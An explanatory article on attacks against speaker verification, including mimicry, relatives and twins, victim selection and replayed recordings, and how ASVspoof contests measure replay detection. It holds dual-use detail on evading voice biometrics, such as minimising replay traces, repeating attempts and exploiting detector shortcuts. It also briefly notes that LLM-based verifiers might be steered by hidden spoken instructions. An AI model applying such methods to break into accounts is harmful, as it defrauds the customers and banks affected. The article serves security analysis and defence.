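# Physical attacks on speaker verification and voice login

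## How a voice login decides, and where it can be attacked

Speaker verification checks a claimed identity by voice. Software compares the person's speech with a sample stored earlier, then accepts or rejects the claim. Barclays Wealth began identifying telephone customers this way in 2013. The technique is now also used for unlocking phones, in voice assistants and for access to some government services, and the user needs only a microphone. But as Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, a fraudster can collect samples of someone's voice in an ordinary conversation, face to face or by telephone.

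A speaker verifier, or verifier for short, accepts or rejects the claim by comparing the speaker's voice with that of the one person named. Research papers abbreviate automatic speaker verification as ASV. Speaker identification is a different task, in which there is no claim to check and the system compares the voice with everyone enrolled. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, distinguish open-set identification, which can return "none of these", from closed-set identification, which always returns an enrolled person's name, even when the speaker is a stranger.

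### One login, from enrolment to decision

When a customer enrols in a bank's voice login, they speak for a while and the bank stores a numerical summary of their voice. NIST, the US standards institute, has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, and in its latest one it supplied 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech per enrolment recording (NIST, 2024). *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that some systems did better with three 10-second recordings than with three 60-second ones.

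Weeks later the customer calls and says a few words. Software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and measures the energy in each frame across a set of frequency bands. *VieSpeaker* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese speech, uses a typical set-up of 80 bands and 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. With these settings, four seconds of speech becomes roughly 400 rows of 80 numbers. Some networks skip this step and learn their own features from the raw waveform.

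A neural network then boils the rows down to a voiceprint, a single vector of numbers that represents who is speaking. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, write the usual structure in one line:

voiceprint = F(P(B(X)))

X is the table of features. The backbone B computes a richer description of each frame. The pooling step P averages over the frames, often keeping the standard deviation as well, so that a long call and a short one yield vectors of the same length. F projects the result to its final size, 192 numbers in FineSpeaker's case. Three families of backbone recur in the literature on attacks:

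- The x-vector network, an early deep-learning design, passes the frames through layers that each combine a few neighbouring moments.
- ECAPA-TDNN keeps that layout, adds weights that favour the more informative channels, and merges features from several layers.
- ResNet treats the features as an image, time by frequency, and runs two-dimensional filters over it.

Developers train such a network to tell thousands of speakers apart. A common training rule adds a penalty margin to the angle between a recording's voiceprint and the centre of its speaker's cluster, which forces voiceprints of the same person close together and those of different people apart. The bank's customer need not be among the training speakers. If the training has worked, voiceprints from any two recordings of the same person point in nearly the same direction.

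That is why the comparison can be so simple. With e for the enrolled voiceprint and v for the new one, the score is their cosine similarity:

score = (e · v) / (|e| × |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two voiceprint vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The verifier accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold and rejects them otherwise. The calculation doesn't take into account where the sound came from, so any audio whose voiceprint is close enough to the customer's will pass, whether it came from the customer or a loudspeaker.

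A newer design skips the explicit comparison and asks a large language model with an audio encoder who is speaking. Kamel and colleagues report that early versions did worse than ECAPA-TDNN on standard tests, but that later training has narrowed the gap and some versions now do better on short utterances. They also expect a new weakness, since spoken instructions hidden in the audio might steer the model.

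Verifiers also differ in what they let the customer say. A text-dependent verifier uses a fixed passphrase, spoken at enrolment and again at every login, so a replay attacker needs only one good recording of it. A bank can make replay harder by prompting for new words each time and checking that the caller said them. A text-independent verifier accepts free speech and can run in the background while the customer talks to an agent. This saves the customer from reciting a phrase, but gives an attacker more choice of what to play. According to Kamel and colleagues, deployed systems often combine the approaches, using background checks for routine calls and a prompted phrase for large transactions.

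### Two kinds of error and their price

A verifier's miss rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects, and its false acceptance rate is the share of illegitimate attempts that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers false acceptances and raises misses. The equal error rate, or EER, is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they are equal. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a verifier's performance in one number, but a bank would not necessarily want to operate at that threshold.

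Suppose a verifier has an EER of 1% and is set to the threshold that gives that rate. In one day, 10,000 genuine customers call, along with 100 zero-effort impostors, who claim someone else's identity but speak in their normal voice. The verifier rejects 100 of the customers and admits one of the impostors, so about half of the 199 callers it rejects are genuine.

A stricter threshold might reduce false acceptances to 0.1% and raise misses to 3% (invented figures, since the real exchange depends on the verifier). The bank would then turn away 300 customers a day and admit, on average, one impostor every ten such days. Compared with the earlier threshold, it would reject 200 more customers and admit 0.9 fewer impostors a day. The change saves money if an admitted impostor costs the bank more than about 222 times as much as a rejected customer.

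The detection cost (papers write DCF, for detection cost function) does the same sum in general form. In NIST's version:

cost = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_FA × (1 − P_target) × P_FA

P_miss and P_FA are the two error rates at the chosen threshold, C_miss and C_FA are the costs of one error of each type, and P_target is the assumed share of genuine attempts. For the bank above, P_target is about 0.99. NIST sets it to 0.01, and to 0.005 in a second variant, with both costs at 1. Those weights suit a search for one person among many recordings better than they suit a login. NIST then divides by the cost of the best answer available without any listening, which here is to reject everybody. For the 0.01 variant, that leaves

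normalized cost = P_miss + 99 × P_FA

and the 1% verifier at its EER threshold scores 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. In other words, by these weights it is worth no more than hanging up on every caller. The stricter setting scores about 0.13. The same verifier can be useless or rather good, depending on where its owner puts the threshold and what the errors cost.

Evaluators find the EER threshold after a test, from trials whose correct answers they know, whereas a live service has to fix its threshold in advance. NIST's primary measure therefore applies a threshold set beforehand, so a verifier with badly calibrated scores does worse on it. This measure does not account for spoofed speech, but combined cost measures add terms for spoofing.

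### How good are current verifiers?

Most published error rates come from VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities, with three lists of test pairs known as original, extended and hard. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the equal error rate (EER) on the original list fell from 8.8% with i-vectors, a statistical voiceprint that predates deep networks, to 0.8% with ECAPA-TDNN. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) compares published results, and the lowest EER is 0.29% on the original list, from a compact network called ReDimNet2-B6. The same network has an EER of 0.52% on the extended list and 0.99% on the hard one.

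These results come from tests on whole recordings under fairly favorable conditions. Borodin and colleagues retrained the same network on nearly 64,000 speakers and tested it on random four-second windows. Its error rate was 0.35% on the original list, but 1.99% after they put the speech through 26 simulated combinations of codecs, noise and filtering. Shortening the speech raises the error rate more, as Yin and colleagues found when they cut the test clips to two seconds, one second and half a second.

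Telephone speech is harder again. Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, worked with the 2024 NIST data, which mixes telephone calls and video soundtracks in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Telephone audio carries half the sampling rate of VoxCeleb and has passed through various codecs. One ResNet model that had an EER of 0.76% on VoxCeleb1's original list had 8.06% on the NIST test, even after the team had fine-tuned it on telephone calls. Language matters as well. *VieSpeaker* took an ECAPA-TDNN trained on VoxCeleb2, a mainly English collection, and tried it on Vietnamese speakers. Across all of these tests, the EER varies almost a hundredfold:

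| Test speech | Verifier | EER |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1 original list, whole recordings | ReDimNet2-B6 | 0.29% |
| VoxCeleb1 original list, whole recordings | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.98% |
| The same, cut to 2 seconds | ECAPA-TDNN | 2.9% |
| The same, cut to 1 second | ECAPA-TDNN | 7.4% |
| The same, cut to half a second | ECAPA-TDNN | 18.6% |
| CN-Celeb (Chinese), whole recordings | eight networks | 7.5–8.8% |
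| NIST 2024, telephone and video | ResNet, ReDimNet and XLS-R models | 6.5–14.4% |
| Four Vietnamese test lists | ECAPA-TDNN trained on VoxCeleb2 | 14.8–28.1% |

A bank line probably falls between the extremes. Its callers use telephones, as in the NIST test, but they mostly speak the language they enrolled in, whereas NIST deliberately mixed languages and recording sources. Borodin and colleagues warn that an EER below 1% on VoxCeleb1 does not prove that a system is robust outside the laboratory.

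Yet even a perfectly representative test of this type would leave out attackers. Each trial pairs two recordings, either of one person or of two different people. When the people differ, they are talking normally, on the phone or in a video, and aren't trying to sound like anyone else. The false acceptance rate in these tables therefore measures how often one stranger's normal voice passes for another's. It puts no limit on how often an attacker using the customer's own voice would succeed. If anything, a verifier that reliably recognizes the customer should give a faithful recording a high score.

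An early experiment that Sahidullah and colleagues describe shows the size of the gap. When the experimenters replaced male impostors with recorded digits of the victim, strung together, the false acceptance rate rose from 1% to 89%. Verifiers have improved enormously since, and the gap remains. The four that Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained had EERs between 1.03% and 2.08% on VoxCeleb1. Each of them accepted every one of the adversarial perturbations that the team had computed against it with full knowledge of the model. (An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, calculated to alter a model's output. The team fed these in as digital files.)

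### Where an attack enters

The path from speaker to verdict runs like this:

mouth → air → microphone → telephone or network → features → voiceprint → score → accept or reject

An attacker can interfere at any point in a voice login. Biometric standards list nine such points, and Sahidullah and colleagues rank the microphone and the transmission link behind it among the most exposed.

| Point on the path | What an attacker can do there |
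|---|---|
| Mouth | Imitate the victim, or have a naturally similar voice |
| Air and microphone | Play a recording, a cloned voice or perturbed audio through a loudspeaker |
| Link from microphone to feature extraction | Swap in a digital file or a synthetic stream |
| Features and network | Tamper with the software or the features it computes |
| Stored voiceprints | Replace the victim's enrolled voiceprint |
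| Score and decision | Overwrite the result |

Attacks in the first three rows need only audio. Those in the last three require breaking into the service's computers, and the defence against them is ordinary computer security.

ISO/IEC's international standard, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers attacks at the sensor. It defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device with the goal of interfering with the system's operation. It calls an attacker who tries to pass as somebody else an impostor, and one who tries to avoid recognition a concealer. It does not cover attacks behind the sensor. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification, covers some of these, namely injection attacks, in which the attacker replaces the captured sample with another before feature extraction begins. ISO/IEC has a working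 draft with the same title.

Speech researchers make a related distinction between physical and logical access. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), which describes the database for a series of public contests in spoofing detection, defines the two by who controls the microphone. In physical access, the system's designer controls it, as in the paper's example of a verifier mounted on a warehouse door. All speech, genuine or fake, has to cross the room to reach the microphone. In logical access, a remote user tries to get into a service, and the contest feeds synthetic or converted speech directly into the system, bypassing the microphone, so room acoustics don't degrade it. The paper treats this as the worst case for the defender.

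A call to a bank doesn't fit neatly into either standard's category, because the caller owns the microphone. A fraudster can hold a loudspeaker to the handset, which is a presentation attack, or feed a cloned voice straight into an internet call, which is an injection. The bank receives telephone audio in both cases and may be unable to tell them apart. The difference matters a lot to the attacker. Audio injected as a digital signal keeps the detail the attacker put into it, apart from what the codec removes. Audio played over the air picks up the loudspeaker's colouring, the room's echo and background noise, which can destroy a finely calculated perturbation.

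### What the attacker knows and holds

Attackers differ in how much they know about the verifier. In the white-box setting, an attacker has full access to the model and can calculate how each tiny change to the waveform affects the score, then use this to adjust the waveform until the score crosses the threshold. An attacker who sees only the scores can also raise them, but more slowly, by trying variations and keeping those that help. Kamel and colleagues call this setting grey-box, while many papers count it as black-box. Most live services reveal only whether an attempt was accepted or rejected, and each failed attempt may draw attention.

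An attacker in that last position can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hoping it also works on the real one. This can work because verifiers often share architectures and training data, but success depends heavily on which two models are involved.

For many attacks, recordings of the victim matter more than knowledge of the verifier. Wang and colleagues observe that attackers can seldom obtain the enrolment recording. Attackers rarely need it, because any recording of the same person should produce the same voiceprint. A replay attack requires only a usable recording and a loudspeaker. Voice cloning lets the attacker choose the words, and Kamel and colleagues report that it now needs seconds of the victim's speech rather than hours. Neither attack requires knowledge of the verifier. Kamel and colleagues conclude that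 cloned voices are a more mature threat in practice than perturbations, which work best with full access to the model and often fail when played through a loudspeaker.

Many services therefore run a spoofing detector alongside the verifier. This model judges whether the audio is live human speech or a replayed or synthetic copy, regardless of whose voice it sounds like. It has few cues for detecting a human mimic, because a mimic's speech is live and natural.

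## Mimics, twins and relatives

The outcome of a mimicry attack therefore depends mainly on the verifier. How far a mimic can move a voiceprint depends in turn on how people produce speech. Air from the lungs sets the vocal folds vibrating, and the throat, mouth and nose filter the sound, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. Phoneticians call the strengthened bands formants. In a neutral vowel the vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, which puts the formants at

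frequency of formant n = (2n − 1) × c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm breath, and L is the length of the tract. A tract of 17.5 cm has its first three formants near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. In one of 16 cm they all lie about 9% higher.

A mimic can change most of what listeners notice. Pitch depends largely on the tension of the vocal folds, while rhythm, accent and word choice are habits that a good performer can swap for someone else's. A mimic can also shift the formants, as all speakers do when they move the tongue and lips to make different vowels, and can lengthen the vocal tract a little by lowering the larynx or pushing out the lips. But nobody can resize their palate or nasal cavity, and it is hard to hold the right distortion through every sound of a sentence. A verifier starts from band energies and averages over the utterance, so its result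 depends heavily on the spectrum, and much of the timing is lost. A listener who hears a politician's cadence and favourite phrase may fill in the rest from memory, which a verifier is not designed to do.

In *Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?*, Mariéthoz and Bengio (2005) hired a professional imitator who knew his targets well. Listeners couldn't tell some of his attempts from the real speakers, but he didn't fool the verifier, which used an early statistical design called a Gaussian mixture model. He did significantly better when he knew the exact words of the genuine recordings, though still not well enough to be accepted.

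### Impressions against verifiers

Other early experiments were less comforting. In 2004 Lau, Wagner and Tran used a Gaussian mixture verifier to search the 138 speakers in the YOHO database for the voices closest to those of two amateurs, who then imitated them. *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2019) reports that false acceptance rose substantially for the closest voices. In a follow-up with two professionals and four amateurs, the professionals did no better than the amateurs against the most similar voice, but they did better when the target sounded less like them.

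Practice with feedback also helps impersonators. *Impersonation from a security systems point of view* describes a 2001 experiment in which D. Elenius let untrained speakers and one professional hear a target repeatedly, replay their own attempts and see a verifier's score. Their false acceptance rate was significantly higher after training. Someone calling a bank doesn't see such a score, but could get one from a downloaded verifier.

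The best figures on professional impersonators come from Finland, where Rosa González Hautamäki and colleagues recorded two of them mimicking eight Finnish public figures. According to the university's summary, *Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems* (2017), some of the impressions fooled both listeners and automatic systems. In an earlier comparison by the same group, mimicry raised the EER of one i-vector verifier from 6.80% to 13.76% and that of another from 4.36% to 7.38%. The EER of an older Gaussian mixture system barely changed, from 10.83% to 10.31%. A bank would fare somewhat worse than the i-vector figures suggest because its threshold stays fixed. At its original threshold, the first verifier would have accepted more than 13.76% of the impressions.

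Vestman and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could use one verifier to pick targets and then fool a different one. They recruited six Finnish amateurs and used a public i-vector system to search 7,365 celebrities in the VoxCeleb collections. For each attacker, the search returned the closest, median and furthest voices, both among all the celebrities and among the 44 Finns. The team also added some famous people regardless of similarity. Each attacker first read the target's sentences in their ordinary voice. Some days later, they listened to the target as often as they liked and imitated them.

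The attacked verifier was an x-vector network with an EER of 3.11% on VoxCeleb1. It scored each pair of recordings with a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the pair is if it came from one speaker than if it came from two. The ranking of targets carried over to this verifier, with the closest scoring highest, then the median ones, then the furthest. Imitation raised the average score by 9.2 points for median targets and 6.1 for the furthest, but lowered it by 5.2 for the closest. If two voices already match, most deliberate changes probably make them less alike. Vestman and colleagues also suspect that people overact when they imitate someone famous.

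They published scores and no false acceptance rates, but the attackers' average scores were far below those of the real speakers. A second x-vector verifier, trained on telephone speech, also resisted the imitations in *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?* (Kinnunen, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2018), a first report on the same recordings. Measurements of the voices suggest why. Most attackers shifted their speaking rate towards the target's, but their pitch changed little and their formants moved slightly closer in only 14 of 24 pairings. In a listening test with 225 people, the imitations sounded, on average, no more like the targets than the attackers' normal voices did.

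Results from six amateurs with one session of practice are weak evidence of what a determined professional could do, and the strongest results against verifiers come from systems that banks would now consider long outdated. Newer evidence is scarce. The survey by Kamel and colleagues, which covers papers up to March 2026, sorts attacks into four families, none of which is human mimicry. There seems to be no published trial of skilled impersonators against ECAPA-TDNN or ReDimNet. Mimicry is probably unreliable, and its success seems to depend heavily on how similar the two voices were to begin with.

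### Voices that run in the family

Relatives have similar voices to begin with, because genes partly determine the anatomy of the vocal folds and tract, and a shared household adds accent and habits of speech. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, measured the effect on neural verifiers. They kept 592 speakers, with 247 family relationships between them, from a collection of YouTube recordings of celebrities and their families, and excluded anyone who also appeared in VoxCeleb, on which the networks had trained. They then computed the EER twice, once with strangers as the impostors and once with relatives.

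| Verifier | EER against strangers | EER against relatives |
|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet | 5.26% | 9.83% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 7.35% | 13.02% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 17.45% | 21.36% |

Even the error rates against strangers are far above the usual VoxCeleb figures. One likely reason is that Mishra and Kinnunen matched the strangers to the family pairs by sex and age difference, which removes the easiest rejections. Same-sex siblings were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister. When the researchers pooled all the impostor pairs, ReDimNet's EER was 5.41%, close to the rate against strangers, because relatives made up only 3.4% of the pairs. The problem would not show up in the results of an ordinary benchmark, which has even fewer relatives.

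Identical twins are the extreme case. In *A test of the effectiveness of speaker verification* (2008), Ariyaeeinia, Morrison and colleagues recorded 49 pairs in clean conditions. According to a later review in *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019), the equal error rate with short utterances was 2.8% over all speakers and 10.5% when each impostor was the enrolled speaker's twin. The old verifier could therefore separate most twins, which Ariyaeeinia and colleagues attribute mainly to non-genetic characteristics of the voice.

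Neural networks still have difficulty telling identical twins apart. *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech* (Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) tested ECAPA-TDNN on conversations and interviews with 20 men, all identical twins. Twins lowered its accuracy substantially, some pairs much more than others, and longer samples improved it. Kudera, Nodi and Roegner (2025) studied identical twins and other very similar voices for forensic purposes, using both human listeners and automatic comparison. There seems to be no large test of twins on the leading networks of 2025 and 2026, so Mishra and Kinnunen's figures for relatives are the closest current guide.

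The best-known test of family resemblance targeted HSBC's voice login, which the bank introduced in 2016, telling customers that each person's voice was unique. In 2017 Dan Simmons, a reporter for the television programme Click, enrolled, and his non-identical twin Joe telephoned the bank, gave the account details and date of birth, and spoke the passphrase while imitating his brother. The BBC reported that the bank let Joe in. It took him eight attempts. FinTech Futures' *Twins win in HSBC voice tricking sting* reports that he could see balances and recent transactions, and that the system offered him the chance to transfer money between accounts but not to withdraw any.

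Non-identical twins share on average half their genetic variation, like any two brothers, so Joe Simmons's success didn't require the rare case of an identical twin. One success by one man can't establish a rate, and the number of attempts may matter more. Suppose an impostor has a 10% chance on each call and that the calls are independent. His chance of getting in at least once is 27% in three attempts, 57% in eight and 88% in twenty. Real attempts by the same person are correlated, but a mimic can also vary his performance between calls. A Click researcher deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system still let them try again.

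HSBC said that it would review how to make the system more sensitive, and Security Today's *HSBC's voice recognition security breached by customer's brother* reports that the bank did increase the sensitivity. A stricter threshold makes it harder for a brother to get in, but it is also more likely to reject a customer with a cold. Limiting the number of attempts would have inconvenienced genuine callers less.

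### Choosing whom to impersonate

An attacker without a useful brother can look for a victim who happens to sound similar. Take a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 and a bank with 50,000 enrolled customers. Assume that comparing the attacker's voice with each customer's is an independent trial with that same probability. Then

expected false acceptances = 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

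chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99.3%

If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted as any particular customer, a bank with about 6,900 customers gives the attacker an even chance of being accepted as at least one of them. Having more customers doesn't increase the risk to each one, but it does increase the risk to the bank if the attacker doesn't mind whose account it is.

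This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Speaker recognition researchers have long used the word "wolf" for a person whose voice resembles many others. Suppose one attacker in ten matches customers at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other nine match nobody. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of matches is still five, but the one attacker finds about fifty victims and the other nine find none.

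In *Identities, Not Pairs*, Khazem (2026) tested a common method of setting a threshold, using images rather than voices. The method uses all pairs of different identities in a calibration set, although each identity recurs in many pairs. It produced false acceptance rates up to 2.87 times the intended level. If a bank has verified its false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 on many pairs drawn from few people, that figure may therefore be less certain than the bank thinks.

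In *Voice Biometrics Security*, Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) fixed a victim, picked the most similar of N other people of the same sex, and counted how often that person's recordings passed. None of the speakers was trying to imitate anyone. The experiment used 2,000 VoxCeleb speakers and two verifiers, one i-vector and one x-vector. At the strictest of three thresholds, the closest of 1,000 impostors passed 12–28% of the time, depending on the verifier and the speakers' sex.

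The team fitted a statistical model to the scores and used it to simulate impostors beyond the speakers they had. This model overestimated the danger at strict thresholds. A corrected version in *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) predicts that a verifier with a false acceptance rate of about 1% would accept the closest of 100,000 impostors around half the time. If each impostor had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, at least one would almost certainly get in. That calculation counts any lucky recording, whereas Sholokhov and colleagues choose the impostor who is most similar on average and estimate how often that person gets in. Their figure is more useful for an attacker who has to pick a victim before calling.

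It is also close to a worst case, since the attacker has the bank's own verifier and the victim's enrolment recordings. In the 2019 experiments, the success rate fell when the search used a different verifier or different recordings of the victim, and it was lowest when both differed and the attacker had few recordings to search with. Keeping the verifier and enrolment audio private therefore gives a bank some protection, though it has little control over the recordings its customers post online.

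## Replayed recordings and the physical access evaluations

An attacker who has a recording of a customer's voice can play it through a loudspeaker, without needing to sound like the customer. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2017) cites evidence that low-effort replay could cause far more false acceptances than voice conversion or speech synthesis. Voice cloning has improved greatly since then, so the ranking may have changed, but replay is still the easiest of the three to carry out.

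Even with a better verifier, a system needs a separate spoofing detector to catch replayed recordings. Customers call from kitchens, cars and cheap headsets, so developers train the verifier's network on speech with added noise and echo until these hardly affect the voiceprint. A replay differs from live speech mainly in having passed through a loudspeaker and picked up more noise and echo, so the training that makes a verifier reliable also makes it insensitive to most of the evidence of a replay.

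### The traces of a replay

Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection*, write out the replay chain for an array of microphones. For a single microphone, and ignoring the directions in which sound travels, their equations reduce to

live speech = S × R × M + N

replayed speech = (S × R₁ × M₁ + N₁) × L × R × M + N

Each letter stands for a quantity that varies with frequency. S is the voice, R is the room around the verifier's microphone, M is that microphone, and N is the background noise. R₁, M₁ and N₁ are the room, microphone and noise of the attacker's original recording, and L is the loudspeaker. R and M appear in both lines, so they can't reveal a replay by themselves, and a detector has to find signs of R₁, M₁, N₁ and L.

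The attacker's microphone usually leaves the faintest trace, since even small microphones respond fairly evenly across the speech range. Its position matters more, because a microphone close to the talker's mouth picks up much more voice than room sound, while one across a table also picks up plenty of echo. Storage may leave a trace too. A file sampled 16,000 times a second holds nothing above 8,000 Hz, and lossy compression removes quiet detail, but an uncompressed file at a high sampling rate preserves practically everything.

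The loudspeaker tends to do the most damage. Small ones can't move enough air to reproduce bass. One tablet that the organisers of a 2019 contest measured had a useful range starting at about 500 Hz, well above the pitch of most adult voices. Loudspeakers also distort, which the equations above leave out. Suppose the output contains a little of the square of the input, so that output = x + a·x². For a pure tone x = cos(2πft), this gives

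output = cos(2πft) + (a/2) × cos(2π × 2f × t) + a/2

The second term is a new tone at twice the original frequency. Speech contains many frequencies at once, so the squared term also produces tones at their sums and differences. Turning up the volume usually makes the distortion worse.

A replayed recording already contains the echo of the room where it was made, and playing it in a second room adds more echo, so each sound takes longer to die away. Noise also accumulates, with hiss from the original recording filling the pauses between words.

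An attacker can reduce all of these traces by recording close to the victim and playing the result through a studio loudspeaker. A traditional telephone line may hide some of what remains, because it removes most of the bass from every voice. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues point out in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* that no acoustic method could tell a perfect digital copy from the original if the attacker fed it into the system after the microphone.

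### Detecting replay with one microphone

The ASVspoof contests, which test spoofing detectors on recordings that the entrants haven't seen, have used the same baseline for replay since 2017. It starts from constant-Q cepstral coefficients. An ordinary spectrogram measures energy in bands of equal width, whereas the constant-Q transform keeps the ratio

Q = centre frequency / bandwidth

the same for every band. Low bands are therefore narrow and high bands wide. This gives fine frequency detail in the bass, where a small loudspeaker's output falls away, and fine timing in the treble. The software takes the logarithm of the energies, respaces the bands evenly and applies a cosine transform, which summarizes the shape of the spectrum in a few numbers. The 2019 version kept 30 numbers per frame and added their first and second rates of change, making 90.

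Two Gaussian mixture models, each a weighted sum of 512 bell-shaped distributions, then describe where those numbers usually fall, one for live speech and one for replays. The detector's score is

score = log p(features | live) − log p(features | replayed)

A high score means the model of live speech fits the recording better. These mixture models ignore the order of the frames, so they mostly measure the colouring of the sound. A longer echo affects the score only through the features' rates of change.

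Neural detectors treat the spectrogram as an image and learn filters that span many frames, which lets them pick up echoes and the content of pauses. Some also use group delay, which is computed from phase and measures how much each frequency lags, because a spectrogram of energies discards phase. Others work directly on the waveform. This flexibility also lets a network exploit any difference between the live and replayed files in its training set, including differences unrelated to replay.

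### 2017: real loudspeakers, fixed phrases

The first replay contest used genuine speech from RedDots, a collection of short passphrases that volunteers around the world had spoken into Android phones. Contributors played the files through various loudspeakers and re-recorded them. The resulting dataset contained 3,566 genuine and 14,466 replayed utterances from 42 speakers. The contributors played the digital originals, not copies made with an attacker's microphone, so the contest tested attacks with stolen files, which are harder to defend against than attacks with secret recordings.

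Replay raised the EER of a Gaussian mixture verifier from 1.76% to 31.46%. An EER of 50% would mean that the scores couldn't separate customers from recordings of them at all. As with the Finnish impressions, a verifier with a fixed threshold would have done even worse.

In *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues later divided the test set into 57 combinations of playback device, surroundings and recording device. The verifier's EER ranged from 2.0% to 48.0% across these combinations. Recordings from noisy places, such as a balcony or a canteen, were among the weakest attacks. The strongest included those that contributors made by wiring the player to the recorder, with no loudspeaker or room in between.

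The baseline detector had an EER of 24.77%, and 20 of the 49 entries improved on it. The best reached 6.73%. Good equipment made replays harder to detect, but background noise did not reliably predict difficulty. One of the easier groups had little noise but a lot of distortion from a netbook's loudspeaker and a webcam's microphone. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* found that the device affected the features more than any other factor and that each device left a different pattern, so a detector can easily learn the devices in its training set and miss others. Similarly, in *Voice Spoofing Detection Corpus for Single and Multi-order Audio Replays* (2019), the baseline, trained on the contest's data, did not reliably detect replays from a new collection of rooms and equipment.

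It is hard to know how much of the contest's best result, 6.73%, came from detecting replay and how much from accidental differences between the genuine and replayed files. After the contest, researchers noticed that some of the genuine files contained stretches of exact zeros. Sound recorded through a microphone in a room almost never does, so a detector could identify those files by their digital silence. Delgado and colleagues say that few files were affected, and the organisers released a corrected version in 2018. But Chettri, in *Voice biometric system security*, built a network about as good as the contest's winner and found that it relied heavily on the first few milliseconds of each recording. Genuine files tended to start with unusually quiet frames.

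An attacker can also exploit a shortcut of this type by imitating it. Chettri showed that such cues could be used to manipulate a detector's output. Recording level carries a similar risk, because anyone can change it with a volume control. Delgado and colleagues added energy measurements to the baseline, tried another classifier, and normalized the features, which removes differences in overall level. Their best version cut the original baseline's EER by 48%. Loudness can therefore be useful if a detector relies on how it changes within a recording rather than on its overall level.

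### 2019: simulated rooms

The 2017 recordings varied so much that it was difficult to isolate the effect of any one factor. For 2019 the organisers therefore simulated all the recordings, using clean speech captured in a nearly echo-free chamber. Their software treated each echo as sound from a mirror image of the talker behind the wall, and imitated loudspeakers using measurements of real ones. It combined three ranges of room size, three of echo and three of distance from the verifier's microphone, giving 27 acoustic set-ups. Three recording distances and three grades of loudspeaker gave nine types of attack in each set-up.

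The 78 speakers were split between training, development and test sets. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (Shahriar, 2026) reports 54,000 recordings in the training set and 29,700 in the development set, most of them replays.

The verifier, an x-vector network, had an EER of 6.47% without attacks. *ASVspoof 2019* reports its error for each type of replay. The error rose most when the attacker had recorded close to the talker or used a good loudspeaker, and those replays were also harder to detect. Replays were easier to detect in echoing rooms because a replay passes through a room twice, but the verifier was less accurate there.

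On the simulated replays, the constant-Q baseline had an EER of 11.04%, and the winner, which combined three neural networks, had one of 0.39%. The organisers also hid some real replays in the test set but didn't count them towards the ranking. The hidden set contained 2,160 replays and 540 genuine recordings, from 26 speakers in three rooms. The winner's EER on that set was 30.74%.

The constant-Q baseline had an EER of 12.73% on the real replays, better than any of the five best entries. The other baseline used the same type of mixture model with different features, and its EER rose from 13.54% to 29.44%, so these results don't show that simple models generalize better.

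Noise is the most likely reason that results differed between simulated and real replays. The simulated recordings had no background noise, so a network could learn to detect faint differences between a direct sound and one that had passed through a simulated loudspeaker. In a real office, air conditioning or traffic can mask those differences. *ASVspoof 2019* supports this explanation by reporting that results for real replays from quieter rooms were closer to those for simulated ones. Overfitting to the simulator probably contributed too, since its loudspeakers and rooms are simpler than real ones.

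### 2021: real rooms again

In the next contest, entrants could train their detectors only on the simulated data from 2019, and the organisers tested the detectors on recordings from nine real rooms. In *ASVspoof 2021*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the team placed three types of microphone at each of six positions in each room, giving 162 combinations of room, microphone and position. The test set contained 94,068 recordings labelled genuine and 627,264 replays.

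Replayed recordings raised the equal error rate (EER) of an x-vector verifier from 6.48% to 45.44%, close to guessing. In *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report EERs of 38.07% for the constant-Q baseline detector and 48.60% for a network working on the raw waveform. The winning system combined mixture models with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and reached 24.25%.

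| Test | Verifier's EER without replay | Verifier's EER under replay | Constant-Q baseline detector's EER | Winning detector's EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, real replays | 1.76% | 31.46% | 24.77% | 6.73% |
| 2019, simulated replays | 6.47% | reported by attack type | 11.04% | 0.39% |
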